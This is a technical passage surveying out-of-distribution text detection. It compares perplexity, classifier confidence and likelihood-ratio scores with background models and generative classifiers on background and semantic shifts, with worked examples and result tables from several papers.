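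These examples don't show that improving a model usually harms detection. Li and colleagues found no consistent relation between fit and detection among flows of different sizes trained on celebrity faces.

Zhang and colleagues prove more broadly that, for practically any score computed from the ID distribution, there is some OOD source that the score can't distinguish from ID text at all. In the nine-word language, suppose a source produces "a" half the time and one particular other word, say "b", the other half. "A" has a surprisal of 1 bit and "b" has 4, exactly as in ID text, so the scores have the same distribution in both sources. Perplexity and the two-sided score therefore both have an AUROC of exactly 0.5, even with a perfect model. Someone who knew to check for the other seven words could still recognise the source easily, because only about one in 100,000 ID texts of 20 tokens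 would contain none of them.

A score can therefore work well against only some OOD sources, and choosing a score means guessing what those sources are like. Perplexity suits sources whose texts the model predicts poorly. The two-sided test can also detect sources whose texts are very predictable, but it has somewhat less power against the others.

### Low perplexity as a sign of machine writing

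Some detectors of machine-written text, such as those Janga and Zhan studied, flag low perplexity rather than high, because generated text tends to be more predictable than human writing. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (Smirnov, 2026) found that between 74% and 98% of the output of commercial models from 2025 had lower perplexity than the median text by a professional writer, at matched length.

Careful human writing is predictable too. Smirnov measured how often a formal human text scored as more machine-like than an informal one, where 0.5 would mean no bias. The result was 0.675 for likelihood under a reference model and 0.907 for a score based on how highly the model ranks each word. Two detectors that adjust the likelihood for its expected value under the model in that context scored 0.328 and 0.454, so they did not have this bias against formal prose.

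He gives the same explanation that Li and colleagues give for OOD detection. The right test for machine authorship would compare a text's probability under machine writing with its probability under human writing. Perplexity roughly approximates only the first, so it can't account for the fact that people also write fluent, formal prose.

Trained classifiers also have this bias. One public detector flagged 56% of formal essays by native English speakers at a threshold meant to give 1% false alarms. Another, which Smirnov trained, gave the median formal essay a 99.5% probability of being machine-written. It gave machine text only 10.5% when the generator was set to choose less probable words. These classifiers don't compute perplexity, but Smirnov argues that they rely on an internal measure of predictability that outside measurements such as GPT-2's perplexity only loosely approximate.

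The size of the problem depends heavily on the threshold. Smirnov's own detector flagged 40% of the formal essays at a 1% false alarm rate, but 5.5% at a threshold that caught 90% of machine text from familiar sources. To catch 90% of the text from unfamiliar generators, it had to flag 69% of formal human writing from other collections.

A two-sided OOD test could treat the same writers unfairly. If the ID data are human messages in a mixture of styles, many of those below the test's lower threshold will probably be fluent and formal. The operator would see these as false alarms, and could miss that they fall mostly on one group of users. Measuring the false alarm rate separately for formal and informal ID text would reveal the problem.

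## Perplexity against classifier confidence under two kinds of shift

A developer who already has a classifier can use its confidence as an OOD score without running another model, so a language model is only worth adding if it detects OOD inputs that the confidence score misses. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* argues that the better choice depends on how the new text differs from the training data.

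The paper divides the features of a text into two groups. Semantic features, such as the words "wonderful" and "dull" in film reviews sorted by sentiment, determine the class label. Background features, such as formality or the kind of thing reviewed, are unrelated to the label. Restaurant reviews are a background shift for a film-review classifier, because they are still either positive or negative. Cookery articles are a semantic shift for a news classifier whose only classes are politics and sport, because they belong to neither class.

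### Why confidence should ignore the background

Write s for the semantic features of a text x and b for its background features. The argument assumes that the two groups are independent of each other once the label y is known, and that the background has the same distribution for every label:

p(x | y) = p(s | y) · p(b | y)

p(b | y) = p(b)

Bayes' rule then gives the probability of a label, with the sum over all classes y′:

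p(y | x) = p(y) p(s | y) p(b) / [ p(b) · Σ p(y′) p(s | y′) ] = p(y | s)

The factor p(b) appears above and below the line, so it cancels. An ideal classifier's confidence therefore depends only on the semantic features. Nothing cancels in the probability of the text itself:

p(x) = p(s) · p(b)

Suppose each review has two words, an opinion word and a noun, and positive and negative reviews are equally common. "Wonderful" has a probability of 0.08 in positive reviews and 0.02 in negative ones, while "adequate" has a probability of 0.01 in both. "Film" has a probability of 0.05 and "waiter" 0.0001 in both kinds of review.

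| Review | p(x) | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| wonderful film | 0.0025 | 0.80 |
| wonderful waiter | 0.000005 | 0.80 |
| adequate film | 0.0005 | 0.50 |

The waiter makes the review 500 times less probable but doesn't change the classifier's confidence. "Adequate" makes the review only five times less probable, but the confidence falls to 0.5, the lowest value possible with two classes. In a longer review, one opinion word would affect perplexity even less, because perplexity averages over every token and most of them may be background.

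The cancellation works only if p(b) is above zero. If the training reviews never mention waiters, the formula becomes zero divided by zero, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine what the classifier should answer. A real classifier still answers, but its confidence depends on how the network happens to extrapolate. So the derivation is a good guide for backgrounds that are rare in the training data and a weaker one for backgrounds that are completely new.

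### A simulation with Gaussian data

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts* first tests the idea on artificial data, where the true p(x) and p(y | x) are known, so neither detector makes estimation errors. Each example is a list of 200 numbers, some semantic and some background, with independent normal noise. The semantic numbers average +1 in one class and −1 in the other, and the background numbers average 0 in both. The best classifier adds up the semantic numbers and gives the background numbers zero weight.

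For semantic shift, the simulation used 40 semantic and 160 background features. It varied the overlap, meaning the share of semantic features common to the ID and OOD data, in steps of 10%, with 20 trials at each step. (The paper describes a larger overlap as a stronger shift, but it is a weaker one.) Both scores were at chance with full overlap and nearly perfect with none. At intermediate overlaps, confidence generally did better, because the density score also picks up noise from all the irrelevant features.

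For background shift, the simulation added the same amount to every background number and varied how many of the 200 numbers were background. Confidence could not improve on chance, because the classifier gives those numbers no weight. The density score can detect the shift if enough numbers move. For a shift of 0.5, its AUROC would be about 0.90 with 160 background numbers but only 0.57 with 20.

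The simulation has the independence assumptions built in, so it shows how large the effects can be, but it can't show that real text behaves this way.

### Fourteen pairs of real datasets

The test on real text used the fine-tuned GPT-2 Small from the second section as the perplexity detector. The classifier was RoBERTa-Base, a masked model of about the same size, trained for three epochs on the labelled ID data. Twelve of the ID/OOD pairs are background shifts between datasets for the same task, either classifying the sentiment of reviews or deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In the two semantic-shift pairs, the OOD texts come from classes the classifier never saw. One pair uses the five largest categories of HuffPost news as ID and the other 36 as OOD. The other uses four classes of Wikipedia text from DBPedia as ID and the remaining ten as OOD.

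The first two numeric columns are AUROCs for detectors trained without OOD text. The third is the AUROC of a word-count classifier trained on ID and OOD examples, and the last is the change in RoBERTa's accuracy from ID to OOD text, in percentage points.

| ID → OOD | Perplexity | Confidence | Word counts | Accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 → IMDB | 0.979 | 0.662 | 1.000 | −1.8 |
| SST-2 → Yelp | 0.987 | 0.575 | 0.998 | +0.6 |
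| IMDB → SST-2 | 0.969 | 0.826 | 1.000 | −6.3 |
| IMDB → Yelp | 0.779 | 0.671 | 1.000 | −0.1 |
| Yelp → SST-2 | 0.989 | 0.859 | 0.998 | −9.3 |
| Yelp → IMDB | 0.866 | 0.618 | 1.000 | −5.0 |
| SNLI → RTE | 0.946 | 0.787 | 0.998 | −22.6 |
| SNLI → MNLI | 0.967 | 0.756 | 0.997 | −12.2 |
| RTE → SNLI | 0.812 | 0.451 | 0.997 | +6.9 |
| RTE → MNLI | 0.814 | 0.555 | 0.970 | +2.2 |
| MNLI → SNLI | 0.757 | 0.561 | 0.997 | −4.4 |
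| MNLI → RTE | 0.680 | 0.765 | 0.967 | −8.3 |
| News, top 5 → rest | 0.602 | 0.789 | 0.720 | – |
| DBPedia, top 4 → rest | 0.754 | 0.888 | 0.996 | – |

Perplexity won eleven of the twelve background pairs, with an average AUROC of 0.88 against 0.67. Confidence won both semantic pairs.

The exception, MNLI to RTE, has at least two possible causes. RTE has two labels where MNLI has three, so the shift is partly semantic. MNLI also covers ten genres, and a language model trained on such varied text may assign lower perplexity to new text. The two pairs that combine MNLI with SNLI support the second explanation. Perplexity scored 0.967 when the ID data was SNLI, whose sentences describe everyday scenes, and 0.757 when it was MNLI.

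The confidence column follows the accuracy column closely. RoBERTa's accuracy fell by more than six points on five of the background pairs, and those five have the highest confidence AUROCs, from 0.756 to 0.859. None of the other seven is above 0.671. The paper's explanation is that a well-calibrated classifier, one whose confidence matches how often it is right, stays confident when it remains accurate. Perplexity doesn't follow accuracy. Its AUROC was 0.987 on the pair where accuracy rose slightly and 0.967 on one where accuracy fell by 12 points.

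### Controlled shifts, genres and larger models

Two datasets can differ in many ways at once, so the paper also tests one change at a time. To create a background shift, it appends between 25 and 200 words of unrelated text to film-review sentences, using Wikipedia for the ID examples and online comments for the OOD ones. Detection by perplexity improved as the added text got longer, while detection by confidence was much less sensitive to length. Because the added text is independent of the label, this test fits the theory better than any of the dataset pairs. It is also easy for perplexity, because 200 words added to a ten-word review make up about 95% of the tokens.

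For semantic shift, the paper starts with 40 news categories as ID and moves them to the OOD side ten at a time. Classifier confidence became better at detecting OOD text as more categories moved. But each move also leaves the classifier fewer classes to tell apart, which makes classification easier and probably raises its confidence on ID text. Some of the improvement may come from this rather than from the larger shift.

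The strongest evidence on background shift comes from the genres of MNLI, because the task, the labels and the way annotators wrote the hypotheses stay the same. The paper forms 20 pairs from fiction, government documents, the magazine *Slate*, telephone conversations and travel guides, using each genre as ID data with each of the others as OOD. Perplexity had the higher AUROC on all 20 pairs, ranging from 0.606 to 0.927 with an average of 0.80. Confidence averaged 0.53 and never exceeded 0.592. RoBERTa's accuracy never fell by more than 6.4 points, and it rose by 5.3 when a classifier trained on *Slate* was tested on government documents.

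Perplexity clearly outperformed confidence on these genres, but it still raises too many false alarms to be usable on them. Its best FAR95 was 0.291, with fiction as ID and telephone conversations as OOD, so catching 95% of the telephone conversations would mean flagging 29% of the fiction. With *Slate* as ID and fiction as OOD, catching 95% of the fiction would mean flagging 91% of the *Slate* text.

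The case for using a language model is weaker with larger models. With RoBERTa-Large and GPT-2 Medium, which have about 350 million parameters each, the score for classifier confidence on IMDB to Yelp rose from 0.671 to 0.745, while the score for perplexity fell from 0.779 to 0.755. Scores on the news categories barely changed. The paper speculates that the larger classifier represents some background features, which an ideal classifier would not need to do. This comparison covers only one dataset pair for each kind of shift, though.

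### How well the conclusion holds

Real features do not meet the derivation's independence assumption. For example, "predictable" is a criticism of a thriller and praise for a bus service, so its link to the label changes with the background. The shift from SNLI to RTE counts as a background shift, but the classifier loses 22.6 points of accuracy, so more than style has changed. The classes of a news site differ in vocabulary and tone as well as topic. Most dataset pairs therefore combine both kinds of shift, and the paper's labels indicate which kind is larger.

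The comparison also includes only two semantic-shift pairs, and on one of them the better detector depends on the measure. On DBPedia, confidence has the higher AUROC but the worse FAR95, at 0.863 against 0.783 for perplexity. Some texts from unseen classes evidently get very high confidence, so catching them means flagging most ID text. Neither detector would be usable at the FAR95 threshold. On the news categories, confidence does better on both measures, with a FAR95 of 0.757 against 0.885.

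The word-count classifier beat both scores on every pair except the news categories, so most of the OOD texts differ from the ID texts in obvious ways that neither score uses well. The classifier scored 0.720 on the news categories, below the 0.789 from confidence, so the paper's description of it as an estimated upper bound doesn't hold for every pair.

Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2023 with the same kinds of model on eight benchmarks. For background shift, they paired the two film-review sets and also paired two toxicity datasets, one of tweets and one of Wikipedia comments from the Jigsaw contest. For semantic shift, they held out classes or used requests outside the known intents.

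| ID data | Shift | Perplexity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Background | 0.797 | 0.679 |
| IMDB | Background | 0.985 | 0.741 |
| Tweets | Background | 0.346 | 0.488 |
| Wikipedia comments | Background | 0.844 | 0.711 |
| AG News | Semantic | 0.507 | 0.648 |
| News Category | Semantic | 0.579 | 0.751 |
| Gangal and colleagues' requests | Semantic | 0.851 | 0.754 |
| CLINC150 (assistant requests) | Semantic | 0.505 | 0.957 |

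On average, perplexity does better than classifier confidence on background shift (0.743 to 0.655) and worse on semantic shift (0.610 to 0.778), which agrees with the original finding. But each half of the table has an exception. With tweets as ID data, perplexity ranked Wikipedia comments as more in-distribution than new tweets. The comments are about four times as long and probably more conventionally worded, and both properties lower perplexity.

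Perplexity has a higher AUROC than confidence on the assistant requests from Gangal and colleagues, but again the ranking depends on the measure. At a threshold that accepts 95% of ID requests, perplexity misses 87% of the OOD requests, compared with 51% for confidence.

Training details may matter as much as the kind of shift. Chen and colleagues got 0.797 on the shift from SST-2 to IMDB, where the original experiment got 0.979 with a GPT-2 of the same size. Their SST-2 training set had only 6,920 sentences, so fine-tuning may not have changed the model much. The gap is even larger on CLINC150, where they got 0.505, close to chance, and Wu and colleagues reported 0.898 for a fine-tuned GPT-2 Small. One paper's perplexity result is therefore weak evidence of how well perplexity can work on a dataset.

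Confidence's performance as a detector also varies with training. In *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks*, Baran, Baran and colleagues (2023) trained RoBERTa-Base on the same three sentiment datasets until its validation score stopped improving, for up to 100 epochs. Confidence scored higher than in the original experiment on all six pairs (0.832 instead of 0.662 on SST-2 to IMDB, for example). They did not test a perplexity detector, but the original experiment's perplexity scores are still higher than their confidence scores on every pair, though only by 0.779 to 0.760 on IMDB to Yelp.

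Their results suggest that the size of a shift matters as well as its kind. Confidence scored between 0.898 and 0.957 when the ID and OOD data were newsgroup posts on very different subjects (computers, politics or sport). It scored only 0.742 on unseen categories of news headlines, lower than on any of the six background shifts.

Baran and colleagues came close to isolating the semantic features in one test, where they replaced news headlines with random words drawn from headlines of the same category. This keeps the vocabulary of each class but destroys the grammar. Confidence detected the altered headlines with an AUROC of only 0.590, and the best of eight detectors that use the classifier reached 0.676. A person would notice the nonsense at once, and a language model would presumably detect it too, since it learns to predict word order.

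In more recent work, Li and colleagues trained BART, another pretrained transformer, to 96.3% accuracy on MNLI. At a threshold that accepts 95% of MNLI pairs, scores based on the model's uncertainty also accepted more than 95% of SNLI pairs, so they were no better than flagging inputs at random.

*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026), which studies how to keep a large language model within an approved subject area, found OOD texts much harder to detect when they differed from ID texts only in topic than when they also differed in style. This result on semantic shift agrees with perplexity's weakness on unseen news classes. But the paper doesn't include shifts in style alone, so it can't confirm that large models still show the full pattern reported in 2021.

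### When the classifier still works

RoBERTa trained on SST-2 classified 94.4% of Yelp reviews correctly, and perplexity identifies Yelp reviews as out-of-distribution (OOD) almost perfectly. Rejecting all of them would discard about 17 correct answers for each error avoided. Most users would consider this a malfunction, even though it meets the definition of successful OOD detection.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that the definition is at fault. They say a monitor in a safety-critical system exists to stop wrong predictions, so researchers should judge it by how many it stops. By that measure, even a perfect OOD detector makes two kinds of mistake. It rejects unfamiliar inputs that the model handles correctly, and it accepts familiar inputs that the model gets wrong. On SST-2, 6.2% of the film reviews fall into the second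 group.

They also point out that background shift has no natural point at which to start calling inputs out-of-distribution. As they brightened a set of photographs step by step, a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, 55% and then 38%. Semantic shift is simpler in this respect, because a classifier can't be right about a class that isn't among its labels, so flagging an example from such a class never discards a correct answer.

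Two papers define their terms to separate shifts that hurt performance from those that don't. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) calls a shift harmful only if it raises the model's expected loss too far above its normal level. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which studies models for tabular data, counts an alarm as false if accuracy has not dropped by more than sampling error could explain. In one of its census datasets, with men as ID and women as OOD, accuracy was 9.5 points higher for women.

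The sampling error comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded measurements is likely to be from its true value. With 1,000 labelled examples, measured accuracy is within about 4.3 points of the truth at least 95% of the time. By that standard, the shifts from SST-2 to Yelp and from IMDB to Yelp are both harmless.

Li and colleagues add that developers usually want a model to give the same answer despite mild background shifts, and design and train it to do so. Making its confidence respond to the background works against that aim. In one of their image experiments, they trained a classifier to be uncertain about a set of example OOD images. Its accuracy on ID classes with an altered appearance then fell by more than ten points.

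There is still a case for flagging background-shifted text. Chen and colleagues defend rejecting it in safety-critical systems, arguing that accuracy tends to drop significantly and errors have serious consequences. Accuracy did fall on nine of the twelve background pairs above, though by less than two points on two of them. Nobody knows the accuracy on a new source until someone labels part of it, and a perplexity alarm at least shows which sources to check.

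*Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026) found that a shift can also make a classifier's confidence less reliable. The task was to pick out names in financial text. A BERT-style model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.922 on familiar text, but only 0.633 on news and 0.615 on tweets. A generative language model was worse at separating its own right and wrong answers on familiar text, at 0.801, but better on news and tweets, at 0.690 and 0.721. So even a shift that leaves most answers correct can make it harder to tell which ones are wrong, and a system that uses confidence to send doubtful cases to a person needs some other warning that the text has changed.

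## Dividing by a background model and using class labels

The best possible score for detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) text compares the text's probability under the OOD source with its probability under the in-distribution (ID) source. Perplexity and classifier confidence don't include the OOD probability. That probability is unknown, but a second language model can approximate it. Class labels can improve the estimate of the ID probability by letting the detector learn a separate distribution for each intent. When Gangal and colleagues combined the two methods on assistant requests, the AUROC rose from 0.954 to 0.982.

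### The best possible score

The first section reached this ratio through Bayes' rule. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a theorem about statistical tests from 1933, leads to the same ratio without any assumption about how common OOD inputs are. Of all detectors with the same false alarm rate, the one that catches the most OOD inputs flags x whenever

p(x | OOD) / p(x | ID)

is above some threshold.

A limit on the false alarm rate restricts which requests a detector can flag. Suppose an operator accepts false alarms on 5% of ID requests. One exact request makes up 5% of ID requests and 30% of OOD requests. Five other requests each make up 1% of ID requests, and together they make up 2% of OOD requests. The detector can flag either the common request or the five rarer ones, but not both. The ratio of OOD to ID probability is 6 for the common request and averages 0.4 for the rarer ones, so flagging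 the common one catches 15 times as many OOD inputs. A detector that flags requests with low ID probability would choose the rarer ones.

Zhang and Wischik point out that the lemma holds at every false alarm rate, so the ratio also has the highest AUROC of any score. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* that this ratio doesn't depend on the classifier's task, so even the best OOD score can miss the classifier's errors.

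Low ID probability is the best signal only if the numerator is the same for every input, like the constant Bishop proposed in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*. In *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010) argue that most work on novelty detection implicitly assumes this. They add that a density threshold can do arbitrarily badly when the novel inputs are far from uniform and overlap with the normal ones. *FLatS* (2023) extends the criticism to distance-based detectors, most of which also estimate only the ID density.

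In an example from Zhang and Wischik, ID values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD values have the same mean but a much smaller standard deviation, say 0.1. Even a perfect model of the ID density gives the OOD values higher density on average, so a detector that flags low density has an AUROC of 0.06. The ratio of OOD density to ID density is highest near 0, so a detector that uses it flags the values closest to the centre and has an AUROC of 0.94. Zhang and Wischik accept low density as a reasonable test for outliers, inputs that are unusual for the ID source. But OOD detection is a different task, because another source can produce inputs that aren't outliers.

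### Stand-ins for the OOD source

Zhang and Wischik use the term OOD proxy for a distribution that takes the place of the unknown p(x | OOD). They show that many published scores amount to a likelihood ratio with one proxy or another. (They write the ratio the other way up, so low values indicate OOD inputs.)

| Score | OOD proxy |
|---|---|
| Plain likelihood | A constant |
| Ratio to a model of other data | A real dataset from elsewhere |
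| Ratio to a background model | ID data with added noise |
| Likelihood corrected for compressed size | 2^(−L(x)), where L(x) is the compressed size in bits |
| Ratio to a local model | A model of the ID images that uses only nearby pixels |
| Entropy of the class probabilities | e^(H(x)) · p(x), where H(x) is that entropy and p(x) the ID probability |

The last row gives a new interpretation of classifier uncertainty. Dividing the proxy by p(x) leaves e^(H(x)), so ranking inputs by entropy is the best possible test against a source that resembles the ID source but produces ambiguous inputs more often. Such a source would produce the review "adequate film" from the previous section more often than the ID source does, and "wonderful film" less often. Zhang and Wischik know of no work on what inputs from this proxy would look like.

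They argue that the density test is the ratio with a constant proxy, so the ratio isn't merely a fix for the density test's failures. They also suggest defining the semantic features of the ID data as those the proxy lacks, which would mean that the choice of proxy determines what the detector can flag as unusual. They leave open whether a proxy that works for one kind of OOD data will also work for others.

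### Cancelling the background

In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) made their proxy by corrupting the ID data. They wanted to recognise DNA from newly discovered bacteria. An LSTM trained on ten known classes of bacteria had an AUROC of only 0.626, and they traced much of the problem to GC-content, the share of a sequence's letters that are G or C. It ranges from 16.5% to 75% among bacteria and strongly affects the likelihood, so an unfamiliar sequence could have a high likelihood just because of its GC-content.

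Their derivation splits an input x into a background part b and a semantic part s, and assumes that the two are independent. The background covers general statistics such as GC-content or, in text, the frequency of very common words. With p for the ID model and p₀ for the background model, the OOD score is

S(x) = log p₀(x) − log p(x)

= [ log p₀(b) − log p(b) ] + [ log p₀(s) − log p(s) ]

If both models predict the background equally well, the first bracket is close to zero. The second bracket remains, and it should be strongly negative for ID inputs, because the ID model has learned their characteristic patterns and the background model hasn't. (Ren and colleagues use the opposite sign.)

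To train the background model, they copied the ID data and replaced a random 10% to 20% of the letters with other letters. This breaks up the characteristic patterns but largely preserves the overall mix. The background model has the same architecture as the ID model, and an optional penalty on large weights further discourages it from memorising detail. These are the AUROCs:

| ID data → OOD data | Likelihood | Ratio |
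|---|---|---|
| Known bacteria → newer bacteria | 0.626 | 0.755 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) → SVHN (house numbers) | 0.095 | 0.931 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) → MNIST (digits) | 0.089 | 0.994 |

On the clothing pictures, likelihood had a correlation of 0.85 with the share of black pixels, and pictures of digits are mostly black. Dividing by the background model removed most of the effect of black pixels. On the bacteria, the ratio reached an AUROC of 0.755, compared with 0.697 for the best classifier-based score. At 0.755, about one in four pairs of an in-distribution and an out-of-distribution example is still ranked in the wrong order.

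Ren and colleagues also trained a binary classifier to tell ID data from damaged ID data. In principle it estimates the same ratio, because its ideal output depends only on p₀(x) / p(x), but it scored 0.635 on the bacteria and 0.455 on the clothing pictures. They suggest that the classifier learned features that reveal the damage but don't carry over to real OOD data. How well the ratio works therefore depends on estimating it with two models that each learn to predict whole inputs.

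Ren and colleagues used separate OOD sets to choose the noise rate and the weight penalty. For the bacteria, they tuned on classes discovered between 2011 and 2016 and tested on classes discovered later. They report that simulated OOD data can be used to choose the noise rate when no real examples are available.

The derivation also implies that if the background cancels, the score can't detect a change in the background. In the two-word reviews, a background model that predicts nouns as well as the ID model would give "wonderful waiter" the same score as "wonderful film". Perplexity did better than classifier confidence on shifts of genre and style, so a ratio that worked exactly as intended would lose that advantage.

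### Noise for sentences

DNA has four letters, but the data of Gangal and colleagues contain about 11,500 distinct words, so they had to decide which words to put in place of the originals. They replaced each word with a probability of 0.5, which worked better than 0.1, 0.3 or 0.7, and compared three ways of drawing the new word w′. Here f(w) is the number of times a word occurs:

| Noise | Probability of drawing w′ |
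|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 / (number of distinct words) |
| Unigram | f(w′) / Σ f(w) |
| Square root | √f(w′) / Σ √f(w) |

If "alarm" occurred 10,000 times and "reservoir" once, unigram noise would insert "alarm" 10,000 times as often as "reservoir". Square-root noise would insert it 100 times as often, and uniform noise would insert both equally often.

The background model is a single-layer LSTM with 64, 128 or 256 hidden units, small enough to add little compute to scoring. It trains only on the damaged sentences. At a noise rate of 0.5, fewer than 1% of seven-word requests stay intact. At 0.1, the low end of the range that worked for Ren and colleagues, almost half would stay intact, and the background model could learn much of what the ID model learns.

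Suppose "snooze my alarm" and "what is it" both have a probability of 0.002 under the ID model, so plain likelihood can't separate them. The background model gives "snooze my alarm" a probability of 0.000004 and "what is it" a probability of 0.001. The log ratios of ID to background probability are

ln(0.002 / 0.000004) = ln 500 ≈ 6.2

ln(0.002 / 0.001) = ln 2 ≈ 0.7

Training on intact requests made "snooze my alarm" 500 times as probable but "what is it" only twice as probable. Gangal and colleagues use this ratio, so high values mean ID. Negating its natural logarithm gives OOD scores of −6.2 and −0.7, so "what is it" is the more likely of the two to be OOD.

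The type of noise changes how the score treats rare words. A background model that fitted its training data perfectly would give the next word w the probability

p₀(w | earlier words) = 0.5 · N(w) + 0.5 · P(w is the original word | earlier words)

where N is the distribution of the inserted words and the earlier words are the damaged ones. The training requests contain about 209,000 words in total. If a word occurs only once and the context gives no clue to it, its background probability is about 0.000005 with unigram noise and 0.00005 with uniform noise. Uniform noise therefore adds about 2.3 nats more to the OOD score of any text that contains the word.

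Unigram noise cancels most of the evidence from rare words but keeps the evidence from how words combine. In the nine-word language, each word is independent of the others, so replacing words with draws from the same frequencies doesn't change the distribution of its texts. The background model would therefore match the ID model, and every text would score 0.

Noise also breaks up repetition in the background model's training text, which worsens the weakness of likelihood on repetitive inputs. An ID model can give a word in a repeated phrase a probability above 0.9, but a background model trained on text with half its words replaced can rarely go much above 0.5. Each repeated word then lowers the OOD score by at least 0.6 nats, so a request looks more in-distribution the more it is padded with a repeated phrase. Gangal and colleagues tested short requests, which rarely contain long repetitions.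 A background model that can predict repeats, such as a compressor or a pretrained language model, would cancel more of the effect.

### Summing over classes

Where an ordinary classifier learns p(y | x), a generative classifier learns p(x | y), the probability of the text given each class, and takes p(y) from the class shares in the training data. To classify a text, it picks the class with the highest product of the two. To detect OOD text, it adds up the products:

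p(x) = Σ p(x | y) · p(y), over all classes y

Suppose 60% of requests are about alarms and 40% about the weather, with these invented probabilities:

| Request | If alarm | If weather | p(x) | Classifier confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| set an alarm for six | 2 × 10⁻³ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁻³ | 0.9997 |
| send Ameena money | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.999 |

The payment request is improbable in both classes, but 500 times as probable among alarm requests as among weather requests. The confidence is therefore nearly as high as for the real alarm request, even though p(x) is 40,000 times smaller.

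Gangal and colleagues used one LSTM for all the classes. Each class has a label embedding, which is a learned list of 20 numbers. The model attaches this list to the LSTM's running summary of the text before computing the probabilities of the next word. Because the model uses the label only at this last step, a detector can run the LSTM once per text and repeat only the final layer for each class.

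A plain language model could represent the same p(x), so the labels can only make it easier to learn. They may help with requests that mix intents. A plain LSTM may give "set an alarm for light rain" a fairly high probability because each word follows naturally from the last few. Summing over classes gives the request a high probability only if the whole request is probable under at least one class.

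For images, Ding and colleagues also give their density model a class label, but they use only the class a classifier predicts instead of summing over all classes. This saves computation, but the score then depends on the classifier's prediction even for inputs that belong to no class.

### ROSTD and SNIPS

Gangal and colleagues named their collection ROSTD, for Real Out-of-Domain Sentences From Task-oriented Dialog. Its ID part is an existing dataset with 12 intents in three broad groups. They removed OOD sentences with fewer than three words and sorted the rest into six categories:

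| Category | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified query | 33.9% | On what website can I order medication? |
| Subjective question | 28.0% | What color goes well with navy blue? |
| Overtly powerful action | 20.6% | fix a pot of coffee |
| Action memory | 12.2% | how much did I spend yesterday |
| Declarative statement | 8.7% | I learned some good words. |
| Speculative question | 6.9% | when is the next episode of General Hospital |

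The shares add up to 110% because some sentences belong to more than one category.

They also used SNIPS, a public set of about 15,000 requests with seven intents, such as getting the weather and rating a book. SNIPS has no OOD requests, so they kept intents covering at least 75% of the training requests as ID and held out the other intents to use as OOD in the tests. They averaged the results over five random splits.

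The held-out requests were not written to be OOD, and some closely resemble ID requests. Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) found in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* that splits were difficult when they separated related intents, such as searching for screen events and searching for creative works. The SNIPS test set is also small, with 700 requests including the OOD ones.

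### What each correction added

| Score | ROSTD AUROC | ROSTD FAR95 | SNIPS AUROC | SNIPS FAR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier confidence | 0.708 | 1.000 | 0.935 | 0.167 |
| Plain likelihood | 0.954 | 0.189 | 0.817 | 0.546 |
| … with uniform noise | 0.947 | 0.367 | 0.900 | 0.446 |
| … with unigram noise | 0.936 | 0.422 | 0.940 | 0.270 |
| … with square-root noise | 0.964 | 0.201 | 0.927 | 0.352 |
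| Generative classifier | 0.974 | 0.109 | 0.852 | 0.446 |
| … with uniform noise | 0.977 | 0.137 | 0.924 | 0.293 |
| … with unigram noise | 0.979 | 0.106 | 0.958 | 0.185 |
| … with square-root noise | 0.982 | 0.074 | 0.942 | 0.222 |

(The paper defines its false alarm measure as the share of flagged inputs that are ID. That can't be what it reports, since a value of 1.000 would mean that the detector caught no OOD requests at all. The figures make sense as FAR95.)

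On ROSTD, the labels and the square-root noise each helped, and together they cut FAR95 from 0.189 to 0.074. The paper states that ratios always outperform the corresponding plain likelihood, but its figures contradict this. Uniform and unigram noise lowered the plain model's AUROC on ROSTD and roughly doubled its false alarms. Square-root noise also left FAR95 slightly higher, but the difference is well within the variation between runs.

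The statement does hold for two other measures in the paper. One is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when OOD requests fill the very top of a detector's ranking. It rose from 0.874 to 0.911 with uniform noise and to 0.893 with unigram noise. Dividing by these background models evidently made the most suspicious requests easier to identify but moved some other OOD requests down the ranking, among the ID ones. This would help a system that flags only its few most suspicious inputs but hurt one that has to catch 95% of OOD inputs.

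Gangal and colleagues repeated the ROSTD tests with only the three broad groups as labels. The plain language model doesn't use labels, so this was effectively a second run of the same experiment, apart from any retuning. With unigram noise, the AUROC was 0.949, compared with 0.936 in the first run, and FAR95 was 0.318, compared with 0.422. Uniform noise barely changed the AUROC this time (0.953 against 0.952 for plain likelihood), while unigram noise again lowered it and square-root noise again raised it, to 0.968. Differences of about 0.01 in AUROC between types of noise are therefore weak evidence that one type is better, but the advantage of square-root noise on ROSTD appeared in both runs.

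On SNIPS, all three types of noise helped, and unigram noise helped most. Rare words probably explain this. SNIPS has about as many distinct words as ROSTD in less than half as many training sentences, so ordinary SNIPS requests contain rare words more often. Plain likelihood penalises ID requests for these words, and unigram noise cancels most of the penalty. ROSTD's OOD sentences cover subjects unrelated to alarms or the weather, so a rare word in that dataset is often a useful sign of OOD text. A developer without OOD examples would have trouble predicting which case applied.

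The gain from labels is less certain than it looks in the table. On SNIPS, the generative classifier's AUROC varied by about 0.07 between splits, twice its average improvement over plain likelihood. On ROSTD the improvement was consistent, but labels may not be the only cause, because Gangal and colleagues chose the generative classifier's checkpoint by its classification score and the plain model's by its perplexity. Three broad labels worked as well as twelve intents (0.976 against 0.974), so the exact intent doesn't seem to matter.

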